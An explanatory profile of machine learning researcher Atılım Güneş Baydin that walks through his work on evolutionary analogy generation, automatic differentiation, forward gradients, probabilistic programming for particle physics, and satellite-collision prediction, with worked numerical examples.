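# Atılım Güneş Baydin: career and research in machine learning

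## Who is Atılım Güneş Baydin, and what did he study?

Atılım Güneş Baydin is a machine learning researcher at the University of Oxford, where he lectures in the Department of Computer Science and leads a group that applies AI to the sciences. He studied in Ankara, Gothenburg and Barcelona, completed a PhD in artificial intelligence in 2013, and then spent a little over two years at Maynooth in Ireland working on automatic differentiation, a way of computing exact derivatives of a computer program. He has worked at Oxford since 2016, at first on probabilistic programming, which means writing a statistical model as a program with random choices and using general-purpose software to infer those choices from data. He has also worked there with particle physicists and with the Frontier Development Lab, a research programme with NASA and ESA branches in which small teams apply machine learning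 to space and Earth science. He co-authored a widely read paper on extreme AI risks. In his Oxford profile, Baydin names scientific discovery as the application that interests him.

### Gradients, simulators and posteriors

A gradient is the list of a function's rates of change with respect to each of its inputs. For example, the gradient of f(x, y) = x² + 3y at x = 2, y = 1 is (4, 3), because a tiny increase in x raises f by about four times that amount, and a tiny increase in y raises it by three times that amount. In machine learning, the inputs are the adjustable numbers inside a model, often millions of them, and f measures the model's error. A training procedure computes the gradient, moves every number a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats.

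A simulator is a program that generates artificial data from assumed causes, such as particle decays or satellite orbits. Scientists usually have the opposite problem: they hold the data and want the causes. Since several causes may fit, the answer they look for is a posterior, the probability distribution over possible causes once the data have been taken into account. Bayes' rule gives its form:

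p(cause | data) ∝ p(data | cause) × p(cause)

Applying this short formula can require a very long computation. For example, to infer a distant planet's atmosphere from its spectrum, an astronomer must try many combinations of atmospheric properties. Each combination requires another run of a computationally demanding simulation of how radiation travels through the gas, according to an abstract in the Oxford AI4Science Lab's *Publications*.

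### Ankara, Gothenburg, Barcelona

According to his August 2016 CV, Baydin earned a bachelor's degree from Middle East Technical University in Ankara in 2005 and a master's from Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg in 2008. The Chalmers programme, Complex Adaptive Systems, included courses in neural networks, chaos theory and computational biology. Martin Nilsson Jacobi supervised his master's thesis on dissipative particle dynamics as part of a European project on artificial cells. This method simulates fluids using particles that each represent a group of molecules, with friction and random forces accounting for the omitted molecular detail.

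The thesis also included trials with evolutionary computation, which Baydin continued to use for the next five years. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, and lets the better ones produce altered copies for the next round. It needs only the scores, not a gradient. Baydin had already used the approach in robotics, evolving central pattern generators (circuits that produce a rhythm without needing a rhythmic input) to control a five-link walking mechanism with two legs. He wrote the paper on this work alone, posted it as a preprint in January 2008, and published it in the *Paladyn Journal of Behavioral Robotics* in 2012.

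In November 2008 he began doctoral research at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA) of the Spanish National Research Council in Barcelona. Ramón López de Mántaras supervised him, and the council funded him with a four-year grant. From February to May 2012 he was at the University of Pittsburgh, visiting Kevin Ashley's group, which works on law, AI and reasoning from past cases.

### Evolving an analogy

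An analogy carries knowledge from one situation, the base, to another, the target. Baydin's doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary Adaptation in Case-Based Reasoning* (2013), begins with a well-known experiment showing that people find this harder than it sounds. Participants had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with a ray that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different angles. Gick and Holyoak reported in 1980 that 10 per cent of participants found this solution unaided. The figure was 30 per cent among those who had first read about a general who splits up his army, sends the groups down separate roads and reunites them at a fortress. It was 75 per cent when participants were also given a hint that the story might help. Noticing an analogy and working it out thus seem to be separate difficulties.

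Most software for analogies only worked out analogies between things it was given. The most influential program, the Structure Mapping Engine, looks for the best match between two descriptions, so somebody has to supply both. Baydin, his supervisor López de Mántaras, and Santiago Ontañón of Drexel University set out to supply only one description, the base, and have the program invent the other, the target. In *Automated Generation of Cross-Domain Analogies via Evolutionary Computation* (2012), they said they believed this open-ended invention was the first of its kind. The nearest precedent they name, O'Donoghue's Kilaza model of 2004, searches a ready-made collection of candidates.

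Their program represents knowledge as a semantic network, a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose arrows are relations. IsA(bird, animal), for example, means "a bird is an animal". Evolving these graphs through random changes would mostly produce nonsense, such as Causes(bird, table), so the program takes every new relation from one of two databases. ConceptNet, which volunteers helped to build, holds roughly 560,000 everyday assertions about 320,000 concepts, and the program ignores any that scored poorly in the contributors' votes. WordNet, a dictionary-like database from Princeton, adds relations among about 117,000 groups of synonyms.

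A run starts with 200 small random networks. To build one, the program picks a concept, looks up the relations it can take part in, attaches one at random, and repeats this until the network has about five concepts. A custom version of the Structure Mapping Engine then gives each network a fitness score by comparing it with the network the user supplied. The engine pairs concepts one to one, using the relations between them and not their meanings. In the textbook example, the sun maps to the atomic nucleus and a planet to an electron, because planets orbit the sun as electrons orbit the nucleus. Connected sets of matching relations score higher than isolated facts.

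To choose a parent, the program draws eight networks at random and compares them in pairs. The fitter of each pair advances with probability 0.8, so weak networks have a small chance of reproducing. Crossover, which mixes two parents, produces 85 per cent of the next generation. If one parent centres on a bird and the other on an airplane, both can fly and are found in the air, so according to the databases either can replace the other in those two relations. The program then swaps what belongs only to the bird (feathers, the forest) with what belongs only to the airplane (a propeller, metal, travel). If it finds no interchangeable pair, it joins the parents through a relation from the databases, such as "art is created by a human". Mutation produces nearly all the rest by adding, deleting or replacing a single concept or relation, and the best network so far always survives.

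Baydin and his co-authors described this work as an implementation of Richard Dawkins's "memes", units of culture that vary and compete as genes do. In one run, they gave the program ten concepts and eleven relations about astronomy, and after 35 generations it had produced a network about an apple. The matches below come from the longer journal version, *A semantic network-based evolutionary algorithm for computational creativity* (Baydin, López de Mántaras and Ontañón, 2014).

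| Network supplied | Network evolved |
|---|---|
| The Earth has a moon | An apple has a leaf |
| The Earth is spherical | An apple is green |
| The moon is spherical | A leaf is green |
| The Earth is a planet | An apple is a fruit |
| A planet is a large object | A fruit is a source of vitamins |
| A planet is in the solar system | A fruit is on a tree |
| The solar system is in a galaxy | A tree is on a mountain |
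| The solar system is part of the universe | A tree is part of a forest |
| A planet has mass | A fruit has a seed |

The engine matched "spherical" with "green", which have nothing in common as properties, only because the Earth shares its roundness with the moon just as the apple shares its colour with the leaf. It matched nine of the eleven relations. Going by the relation labels, the unmatched concept is matter, although the article's commentary identifies it as mass. A second run, on family relations, took 42 generations and matched a mother with a clarinet, a father with a drum and the home with a music hall.

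Baydin and colleagues considered the apple example comparable with the classic analogy between the atom and the solar system. That seems generous, because Rutherford's analogy explains the orbits by an attraction at the centre, while the apple network lists parts, places and categories but no causes. They partly concede this, saying that their networks allow only simple relations between two concepts and cannot easily express a causal link between one group of facts and another. They also say that they picked each of the two examples by hand from about a hundred runs on the same network because it looked interesting. The runs show that the program can build a large structural match from nothing, usually within 50 generations and in about 45 minutes on an ordinary laptop. They don't show how often readers would find the result worth having, since Baydin and colleagues did not ask any. The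 2012 paper won the Cognitive Science Society's Best Student Paper Award at that year's International Conference on Computational Creativity in Dublin.

### Analogies for mediators

In his thesis, Baydin applied the same components to case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by retrieving a similar old one, adapting its solution and storing the result. Such systems usually work within one subject. He chose mediation as his test because a family quarrel and a quarrel between states may have the same structure but share almost no words.

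His main example comes from MEDIATOR, a program from the 1980s. Two sisters want the same orange, but one needs the peel for a cake and the other needs the pulp for a drink, so each can have all she wants. In the second dispute, Egypt and Israel both want the Sinai Peninsula after the 1973 war, Egypt for its sovereignty and Israel for its security. The engine maps the sisters to the two countries, the orange to Sinai, the cake to sovereignty and the drink to security. The peel and pulp have no counterparts yet, but the mapping implies that Sinai should also have two parts, one that serves sovereignty and one that serves security.

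To find them, the program first adds relations from the common-sense databases to its description of the new dispute. In Baydin's illustration, growing the Sinai network from five concepts to seven brings in "civilian" and "military", which leads to a solution in which Egypt gets civilian control and Israel gets military control. This roughly describes a settlement under which Israel withdrew from the peninsula. Growing the network further also brings in "door lock", "Canada" and "revolver". If this kind of substitution doesn't give an acceptable answer, the design uses the evolutionary algorithm to generate one.

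The evaluation used 19 disputes. Sixteen are imaginary or simplified from real events, such as the Iranian hostage crisis and the sale of a Seville brewery, and three come from the files of a family mediator, Josep Redorta. Baydin found many links between the cases when he compared them by structure, but almost no overlap when he compared them by the names of the concepts they contain. He also sorted the cases by structure into three clusters and read a theme into each: disputes over access rights, disputes in which changed circumstances call for a new arrangement, and disputes that end in dividing something up. He called the result remarkable but said that learning more would require a larger and more representative set of cases. His caution is warranted because the clusters depend on how each dispute was turned into a network, and he supplied the themes afterwards.

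The retrieval scores are mixed. For the unsolved Sinai dispute, the orange case and Sinai's own stored record tie for the highest score at 8.6, ahead of 6.6 for the next best. But Baydin notes that the orange and Sinai cases were designed to have equivalent structure, so the match was almost guaranteed. Elsewhere the ranking looks odd. In one imaginary case, a child gets to use another child's bookshelf in exchange for sweets. For the unsolved version of that dispute, the brewery sale scores 13.2 and the bookshelf case's own record only 6.6. This is probably because the score adds up every mapping the engine finds, so a network with many partial matches can outscore one that fits well.

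None of the experiments in the evaluation chapter measures the quality of a proposed solution, and no mediator judged the program's answers. Baydin demonstrated the evolutionary fallback, which gives the thesis its title, in the analogy runs but not in a dispute. He left out the negotiation, in which the parties would state their views and accept or reject proposals. He also reported that the simple networks often made it hard to represent a case faithfully.

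The thesis title page is dated September 2013 and has the words "cross-domain analogies", where Baydin's CV has "inter-domain". The Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona awarded him the doctorate summa cum laude that November, and the jury cited "the exceptional novelty and interdisciplinary nature of the research". By then he had been working at Maynooth for two months.

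## What did he contribute to automatic differentiation?

Baydin was a postdoctoral researcher in Barak Pearlmutter's Brain and Computation Lab at Maynooth from September 2013 to December 2015. There he moved from evolutionary search to derivative-based methods. He and Pearlmutter were still publishing together in 2022.

Baydin and Pearlmutter wrote a survey, *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, with Alexey Radul of MIT and Jeffrey Siskind of Purdue. It came out as a preprint in 2015 and in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2018. They observed that researchers in machine learning and automatic differentiation had known little of each other's work and had sometimes rediscovered each other's results. Engineers in fluid dynamics and atmospheric science were using automatic differentiation while machine learning researchers still spent much effort working out derivatives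 by hand. The history of backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, illustrates the gap. Seppo Linnainmaa described the underlying method in 1970 and Bert Speelpenning automated it for general programs in 1980, but neural network researchers reinvented it several times before David Rumelhart and his co-authors made it famous in 1986.

### Forward and reverse mode

Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule to each elementary operation in a program, so only rounding limits its accuracy. The survey's example is f(x₁, x₂) = ln x₁ + x₁x₂ − sin x₂ at the point (2, 5). A computer evaluates this in five steps, and the derivative of each step is known.

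| Step | Value | Forward mode: its rate of change with x₁ | Reverse mode: rate of change of y with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 1 | 5.5 |
| x₂ | 5 | 0 | 1.716 |
| a = ln x₁ | 0.693 | 0.5 | 1 |
| b = x₁x₂ | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| c = sin x₂ | −0.959 | 0 | −1 |
| d = a + b | 10.693 | 5.5 | 1 |
| y = d − c | 11.652 | 5.5 | 1 |

Forward mode fills its column from top to bottom, alongside the values. It starts with 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, because only x₁ is changing, and ends with the derivative with respect to x₁, 5.5. A second run, starting with 0 and 1, gives 1.716 for x₂. Starting with any other pair of numbers v gives the directional derivative ∇f·v, the rate of change of f when the inputs move along v.

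Reverse mode first computes all the values and then fills its column from bottom to top, starting with the derivative of y with respect to itself, which is 1. Since x₂ affects y through both b and c, its entry is the sum of 1 × 2 from the product and −1 × cos 5 from the sine, which is 1.716. One backward pass gives the whole gradient, (5.5, 1.716).

With two inputs the difference hardly matters, but a neural network may have millions of inputs (its adjustable weights) and one output (its error). Forward mode would then need millions of runs to get the gradient, while reverse mode needs one. Reverse mode uses more memory, however, because the program has to keep a record of the forward calculation. For example, it needs the values x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5 to differentiate x₁x₂ on the way back. In the worst case this record grows in proportion to the number of operations. Checkpointing reduces it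 by storing only some of the values and recomputing the rest.

Baydin and colleagues timed different ways of computing the derivatives of a formula for the free energy of a mixed fluid. With 50 variables, reverse mode took about twice as long as evaluating the formula itself, forward mode 7.7 times as long, and numerical differentiation 28.6 times as long. With one variable, numerical differentiation was the fastest and reverse mode the slowest.

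Numerical differentiation changes an input by a small step h and divides the resulting change in output by h. In the example, raising x₁ by 0.1 gives a derivative of about 5.488 instead of the exact 5.5. A smaller step reduces this error until rounding error outweighs the gain, because the computer is then subtracting two nearly equal numbers. The method also needs at least one extra evaluation of the function for every input. Symbolic differentiation avoids these errors by deriving a formula for the derivative from the original formula. However, it requires a closed formula, and careless use can produce formulas exponentially longer than the original.

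Much of the survey's value came from distinguishing these methods. Machine learning practitioners had been using "autodiff" for almost any method that saved them from working out derivatives by hand. Baydin and his co-authors reserved the term for methods that compute derivative values, not formulas, as the code runs. Working this way lets automatic differentiation handle loops, branches and recursion, because whichever path a program takes, it carries out a list of elementary operations. The survey also showed that backpropagation is a special case of reverse mode, which applies to ordinary programs as well as neural networks. Baydin later joined physicists who want to use that generality to design particle detectors.

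### DiffSharp, Hype and nested derivatives

At Maynooth, Baydin also wrote DiffSharp, an automatic differentiation library for Microsoft's .NET languages, which include F# and C#. He wrote Hype for deep learning. It resembles the Torch framework of the time but supports nested differentiation, so it can differentiate programs that themselves compute derivatives. In March 2015 he spoke about automatic differentiation at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, where one of his hosts was Don Syme, who designed F# and later became his co-author.

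Nesting makes it possible to compute second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes and can reduce the number of training steps. A model with a million weights has a trillion second derivatives, too many to compute routinely, but training often only requires knowing how the gradient changes along one direction. Pearlmutter had published an efficient way to compute this in 1994. In the example, forward mode along x₁ amounts to a program that computes 1/x₁ + x₂. Applying reverse mode to that program gives (−0.25, 1), the rates at which the two parts of the gradient change as x₁ increases. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

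Nested derivatives can also help tune the training procedure. A learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and people usually choose it by trial and error. To calculate how the final error depends on the learning rate, a program must differentiate the entire training run, which already computes a gradient at every step. In his 2016 CV, Baydin listed such "exact hypergradients" among his research aims.

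The method he published at the ICLR conference in 2018, with Robert Cornish, David Martínez Rubio, Mark Schmidt and his Oxford colleague Frank Wood, is much cheaper because it looks back only one step. Hypergradient descent asks whether the latest step would have been better with a slightly different learning rate α. If θ stands for the weights, the chain rule gives this update:

αₜ = αₜ₋₁ + β ∇f(θₜ₋₁) · ∇f(θₜ₋₂)

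The learning rate rises when two successive gradients point in similar directions, making their dot product positive, and falls when the last step overshot and the gradients oppose each other. For example, minimising x² from x = 10 with α = 0.01 gives gradients of 20 and then 19.6, so with β = 0.0001 the rate rises to about 0.049. The method requires storing one extra gradient and computing one dot product.

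Baydin and his co-authors added the rule to ordinary gradient descent, to a version with momentum, and to Adam, a popular method that scales the step separately for each weight. In image-classification tests, the rule greatly reduced the need to tune the initial learning rate by hand, though the user still has to choose β.

### Gradients without backpropagation

Forward mode has no backward pass and needs no record of the calculation, but a full gradient takes one run per input. In 2022 Baydin, Pearlmutter and Syme, together with Wood and Philip Torr, another Oxford colleague, proposed making do with a single run. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2022), in *Gradients without Backpropagation*, defined the forward gradient as

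g = (∇f · v) v

The program draws a random direction v, uses forward mode to compute the exact slope along it, and multiplies v by that slope. If the slope is negative, the result points the opposite way from v. The components of v must be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

To see why this works, write out one component of the estimate:

gᵢ = (∂f/∂θᵢ) vᵢ² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (∂f/∂θⱼ) vᵢvⱼ

The mean of vᵢ² is 1, and the mean of vᵢvⱼ is 0 because vᵢ and vⱼ are independent. On average, only the wanted derivative remains, so the forward gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

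In the earlier example, the direction (1, 1) has slope 5.5 + 1.716 = 7.216 and gives the estimate (7.216, 7.216). The direction (1, −1) has slope 3.784 and gives (3.784, −3.784). Their average is the gradient, (5.5, 1.716), but either estimate alone is poor. The first makes the two inputs look equally important, and the other has the wrong sign for the derivative with respect to the second input.

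The experiments trained three kinds of model to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images. Both methods ran for the same number of steps with the same learning rate.

| Model | Cost per step, relative to backpropagation | Time to reach backpropagation's best validation loss, relative to backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.555 | 0.553 |
| Three-layer network, higher learning rate | about 0.59 | 0.211 |
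| Convolutional network | 0.649 | 0.514 |

In the middle result, the forward gradient was more than four times as fast as backpropagation. Baydin and his co-authors speculated that its noise might help training explore. A simpler possible explanation is that they did not tune the learning rate separately for each method, and backpropagation might have caught up with a larger one. The two methods improved almost identically per step when the learning rate was ten times smaller.

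They also found no practical difference in memory use, although one of the method's main attractions is that it avoids the stored record. Their scaling test went up to 100 layers but measured only time and memory per step, not whether such a network learned anything. They were "cautiously optimistic" about faster training and invited others to check. The Oxford AI4Science Lab lists the paper as a working paper.

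### The trouble with random directions

An unbiased estimate can still be wrong by a large amount each time. Qin and Huang (2026), in *Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients*, give the variance of each component when v comes from a Gaussian distribution: ‖∇f‖² + (∂f/∂θᵢ)². Adding this up over all n components gives

total variance = (n + 1) ‖∇f‖²

In the two-input example this is 3 × 33.2, or about 100, so a typical error is around 10, while the gradient has length 5.8. With a million weights, the typical error is a thousand times the length of the gradient. Averaging the estimates from K directions divides the variance by K, so reducing the typical error to the length of the gradient would take about a million runs. Ordinary forward mode computes the exact gradient in the same number of runs.

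Small steps partly avoid this problem because errors from many steps partly cancel, but the steps may have to be tiny. *Memory Savings at What Cost?* (Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) compiles convergence bounds in which the largest safe learning rate for forward gradients shrinks roughly in proportion as the number of weights grows, while the limit for backpropagation does not.

Ren, Kornblith and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses*, soon tested the original method on harder images. On ImageNet, with 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, it misclassified 97.7 per cent of the test images, compared with 36.8 per cent for backpropagation. To improve it, they applied the random changes to the outputs of the network's units, which are far fewer than its weights, and split the network into small pieces, each with its own measure of error, or local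 loss. One of the larger networks had about a quarter of a million local losses.

This brought the ImageNet error down to 58.4 per cent. Exact gradients of similar local losses gave 54.4 per cent, so most of the remaining gap came from training the pieces separately, not from noise. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the repaired method slightly beat backpropagation, with 30.7 per cent error against 33.6. This was a weak comparison, because backpropagation had fitted the training images perfectly in a small network without the usual data augmentation. The repair also loses some of the memory advantage because it has to store the units' outputs.

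Tests on a standard network show the difficulty more clearly. In *Can Forward Gradient Match Backpropagation?*, Fournier, Rivaud and colleagues (2023) used ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and replaced the random directions with directions computed from small auxiliary networks. With the network split into eight blocks, the computed directions reached at best 92.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.5 for backpropagation, and 45.8 per cent on a reduced-resolution ImageNet, compared with 54.6. With 16 blocks, random directions reached about 50 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 5 per cent on ImageNet.

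Better directions therefore help a great deal, but it is less clear that the forward gradient does. Fournier and his co-authors also trained each block on its auxiliary network's error alone, with no forward gradient, and reached 92.1 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the information from the end of the network had made no measurable difference there.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have kept looking for better guesses. *Towards Scalable Backpropagation-Free Gradient Estimation* (Wang, Markou and Campbell, 2025) builds on an earlier method that uses the next layer's weights to choose plausible directions. That method reduces the noise but biases the estimate. Wang and colleagues adjusted the weights so that all directions within a chosen subspace count equally, and kept only the most important directions. In a network with layers of 128 units, about ten directions captured most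 of the true gradient. Training accuracy rose only from 31.2 to 32.4 per cent, on a small synthetic dataset and before training had converged. They report larger gains in wider networks. *Backpropagation-Free Metropolis-Adjusted Langevin Algorithm* (2025) applies forward mode to a different task, drawing random samples from a probability distribution.

Qin and Huang remove the gradient noise from part of the network. In a small language model with 16 million weights, the final layer, which predicts the next token from the model's internal representation, holds about 80 per cent of the weights. Its gradient has a simple formula, so they compute it exactly and use forward gradients only for the earlier layers, called the trunk. They measured the result by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty.

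| Training method | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 150 |
| Exact final layer, trunk trained with very small steps | 387 |
| Exact final layer, random trunk left untrained | 668 |
| Exact final layer, trunk trained with ordinary steps | 1,733 |
| Forward gradient throughout | 2,885 |

Training the trunk with ordinary steps was worse than not training it. Qin and Huang attribute this to the Adam optimizer, which took full-sized steps even where the estimate was almost entirely noise. Cutting the trunk's steps to 3 per cent of their usual size fixed the problem. The method used 35 per cent less memory than backpropagation but took 3.2 times as long per step.

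That memory comparison leaves out checkpointing, which Panchal and colleagues consider a common fault in the field. They tested models with up to 13 billion weights, mostly training only small add-on modules. This should favour forward gradients because there are fewer weights to train. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to sort news articles by topic, checkpointed backpropagation reached 94.2 per cent accuracy with 11.7 gigabytes of memory. The basic forward gradient reached 80.5 per cent with 12.2 gigabytes and needed 3.2 times as much computation in total. Averaging ten directions raised its accuracy to 86.2 per cent but took about 64 times as much computation as backpropagation. A faster implementation didn't change the overall result in a small test network, so the problem seems to lie in the algorithm.

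For training large models on ordinary hardware, this is strong evidence against the hope that Baydin and his co-authors expressed in 2022. Forward calculation may still save memory if it avoids random guesses. The algorithm in *Moonwalk* uses a memory-efficient backward pass to find how the error depends on the network's input, then reconstructs the exact gradients of the weights in a forward pass. It runs as fast as backpropagation and can train networks more than twice as deep in the same memory.

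Panchal and colleagues also warn against dismissing forward gradients altogether, since they may suit small models. Forward gradients may also be useful on hardware where a backward pass is impractical. Optical and analogue chips can run a network forwards with very little energy, but backpropagation through them requires either sending signals backwards through the device and measuring them inside it, or keeping an accurate digital copy of the device. Qin and Huang were considering such chips, though they ran their experiments on conventional processors.

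## How has he applied machine learning to particle physics and space science?

In 2016 Baydin joined Oxford's Department of Engineering Science as a postdoctoral researcher with Frank Wood, who had helped develop a probabilistic programming language called Anglican. DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, funded them both through a programme on probabilistic programming. By 2019 Wood had moved to the University of British Columbia, and Baydin was in Philip Torr's computer vision group at Oxford, on a grant that also supported Torr. Wood's departure probably explains the change of group, but the two kept collaborating and Baydin's subject stayed the same. A 2020 speaker biography from the Applied Machine Learning Days conference describes his work in Torr's group as inference in particle physics simulators.

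### Inference compilation

To find the posterior in a probabilistic program, the software must work back from an observed output to the random choices that could have produced it. Importance sampling, a simple method, runs the program many times and gives more weight to runs whose output resembles the observation. But if the program makes thousands of choices, almost no run resembles it closely, and most of the computation is wasted.

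Le, Baydin and Wood (2016), in *Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming*, trained a neural network to make better guesses about the choices a probabilistic program had made, given its output. They ran the program many times and recorded the choices and output of each run. Each run supplied a training example with a known answer, so they could generate as many examples as they needed. The network learned to assign a probability q to the possible values of each choice, given the output. Training minimised the average of −log q(choices | output), which is large when the network assigns the true choices a low probability.

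The number of choices can vary from run to run, because one choice may decide which part of the program runs next. The network therefore has a recurrent core, which processes the choices in order and retains information about earlier ones. The network gains a new module whenever a choice appears for the first time in training.

For a new observation, the program runs again, but it now draws its choices from the network's proposals. Each run receives the weight

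w = p(data | cause) × p(cause) / q(cause | data)

For example, suppose a signal comes either from a common decay, with prior probability 0.9, or from a rare one, with prior probability 0.1. The common decay produces this signal 10 per cent of the time and the rare one 80 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the common decay a posterior probability of 53 per cent. Now suppose a badly trained network proposes the rare decay in 80 runs out of 100. Each of those runs has a weight of 0.1 × 0.8 / 0.8 = 0.1, for a total of 8. The other 20 runs each have a weight of 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.45, for a total of 9. The common decay's share of the total weight is 9/17, or 53 per cent, which matches the result from Bayes' rule.

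The weights can correct the network's errors, as long as the network sometimes proposes each plausible cause. Poor proposals make the method slower, because it needs more runs to give a reliable answer. But the weights can't correct errors in the simulator itself, as a test with Captchas showed. Captchas are the distorted words that websites use to keep out automated visitors, and Le and colleagues wrote programs to draw seven styles of them. After about 16 million training examples, their method read 91.0 to 99.9 per cent of new images from the same programs, depending on the style, in less than a tenth of a second each.

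The method at first read fewer than 10 per cent of real Captchas. The team adjusted the font sizes and visual noise in their programs, and the rates rose to 81 per cent for Wikipedia and 42 per cent for Facebook. Le and colleagues concluded that unlimited simulated data prevents a network from overfitting a particular training set, but not from overfitting the simulator.

The textbook *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (2018) credits the general approach to both this work and an earlier paper by Brooks Paige and Wood. The earlier method required a fixed set of unknowns, and Le, Baydin and Wood extended the approach to programs that can make any number of choices.

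### Running a particle simulator in reverse

Particle physicists already had detailed simulators, but probabilistic programming languages generally required users to rewrite a model from scratch. This was impractical for Sherpa, a simulator of particle collisions with nearly a million lines of C++ code. In *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in the Quest for Physics Beyond the Standard Model* (2018), Baydin, Heinrich and colleagues left Sherpa almost unchanged and took control of its random numbers. Whenever Sherpa requests a random number, the request goes to their software, PyProb, which can record the number or choose it. PyProb also records which part of Sherpa's code made the request, so physicists can trace an inferred value to a particular physical process.

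They tested this on the tau lepton, a heavy relative of the electron that quickly decays into other particles. Physicists study tau decays partly because the Higgs boson can decay into taus. The input was a simulated pattern of energy in a detector divided into 20 × 35 × 35 cells. From this pattern, the software had to infer the tau's momentum, the type of decay and Sherpa's other random choices. In the experiments, these choices arose at about 24,000 different places in the program.

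For comparison, the team used a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which repeatedly changes some of the random choices, reruns the simulator, and accepts or rejects the change according to how well the result fits. With enough runs, it closely approximates the true posterior. In this case it took about a million runs to settle down and roughly another 100,000 for each independent sample, so 7.7 million runs gave fewer than 80.

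That calculation took 115 hours on one node, a single computer in a cluster. Inference compilation gave closely matching posteriors in less than half an hour on 20 nodes of the same type. *Etalumis*, a companion paper (Baydin, Shao and colleagues, 2019), reported a 230-fold speedup using 24 newer nodes. Much of that reduction in elapsed time came from the extra machines, and the saving in total computing time was about tenfold. Being able to use many machines is still an advantage, because each step of a Markov chain depends on the one before.

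Training the network took a further two days on 32 nodes, or about 1,500 node-hours. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN produces millions of collisions every second, and the trained network saves roughly 100 node-hours on each one it analyzes. The savings therefore match the computing time used for training after about 15 collisions.

Some tau decays are about 10,000 times as common as others, so a network trained on ordinary runs would get very few examples of the rare ones. Baydin and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of each type and used the weights to restore the true proportions. In one test, a rare decay into three kaons left a pattern much like that of a common decay into a pion. The network's unweighted output favoured the kaon decay. After weighting, the pion decay was more probable, with a small probability left for the kaons, and the Markov chain gave the same result. Although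 the particle had in fact decayed into kaons, favouring the pion decay was the right inference from an ambiguous signal.

*Etalumis* dealt mainly with scaling up the training. The team recorded 15 million Sherpa runs (1.7 terabytes) and trained a network with about 172 million weights on 1,024 nodes of the Cori supercomputer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Runs that take different paths through Sherpa need different parts of the network, which makes it hard to keep all the processors busy. Sorting the runs by path made training up to 50 times as fast. Even so, training on Cori averaged only about half the speed that perfect scaling from one node would have given.

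Baydin was the first author of both papers, which had 15 and 17 authors from institutions including CERN, Intel and Lawrence Berkeley. Both papers were demonstrations that used simulated observations and a simplified detector. Baydin and colleagues left more complex decays, a detailed detector simulation and a full analysis of collider data for future work. The Captcha results suggest why analysing collider data matters. Agreement with the Markov chain shows that the network has inverted Sherpa correctly, but not that Sherpa and the detector model match a real experiment closely enough.

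Baydin also joined the MODE collaboration, which works on detector design. Its 2022 white paper outlines a plan for a differentiable model of an entire instrument, so that researchers can optimise the instrument's geometry, materials and data analysis together.

### The Frontier Development Lab

Most of Baydin's space research comes from the Frontier Development Lab. In *Machine Learning in Space*, a talk at an Oxford conference, Baydin (2023) described the lab's two main branches. NASA's Ames Research Center and the SETI Institute run the US branch, while ESA and the University of Oxford run the European one. A typical team has four doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, two from machine learning and two from the relevant scientific field. Faculty supervise the teams, and companies such as Google, Intel and Nvidia provide computing power.

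An undated University of Oxford profile, *Atilim Güneş Baydin*, lists him as faculty and as a member of the programme's AI Technical Committee. This helps to explain why he is the last author of several of the papers below, a position that usually goes to a senior supervisor.

### Kessler: predicting collision warnings

More than 34,000 known objects over 10 centimetres long orbit the Earth, and most of them are debris. In low orbit they travel at about 28,000 kilometres per hour, so one collision can produce fragments that cause more collisions. The Kessler project is named after Donald Kessler, a NASA scientist who described this chain reaction with Burton Cour-Palais in 1978.

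When a satellite may pass dangerously close to another object, its operator receives a series of warnings, usually about three a day for a week. Each gives the two objects' predicted positions and velocities at the closest approach, with their uncertainties. Moving the satellite uses up limited resources, and the operator must decide about a day before the approach whether to do it. The Oxford AI4Science Lab's *Kessler* (2021) presents two ways to help operators, developed by a team of ten that included three ESA specialists.

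*Spacecraft Collision Risk Assessment with Probabilistic Programming* (Acciarini, Metz and colleagues, 2020) describes the team's probabilistic program, which draws two orbits from distributions based on real catalogues and simulates the objects' motion for seven days. If the objects pass within 5 kilometres of each other, the program simulates imperfect tracking measurements and turns them into warnings. PyProb, the software from the Sherpa work, can then infer which orbits might have led to a given warning.

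Acciarini and his co-authors tried this on one simulated encounter, using the first of its 16 warnings. For inference, they used ordinary importance sampling with 70,000 samples and no trained network. The warning was most informative about the size, shape and tilt of the two orbits. It gave little information about the other three numbers that define each orbit, which they expected because the orbits were nearly circular. The test was preliminary, with a fast but imprecise orbit model whose measurement errors they matched to ESA data by eye. They were still working with satellite operators on an evaluation with real warnings.

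The other approach used real data: 199,082 anonymised warnings from 2015 to 2019, which ESA had released for a competition to predict the final collision risk. In *Towards Automated Satellite Conjunction Management with Bayesian Deep Learning*, Pinto, Metz and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict the next warning, including when it would arrive, so that operators could calculate the risk with their existing methods. They argued that operators would not trust a network that simply labelled an encounter as high or low risk. High-risk encounters were also too rare to provide many examples for training such a network.

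The network predicts 52 quantities. It makes each prediction many times, each time with a random fifth of its internal units switched off, and the spread of the results estimates the uncertainty. Using the previous warning as the prediction for the next gave a baseline mean squared error of 0.2433 on standardised data. A single prediction from the network reduced this to 0.1753, and averaging 50 predictions reduced it to 0.1419, 42 per cent below the baseline.

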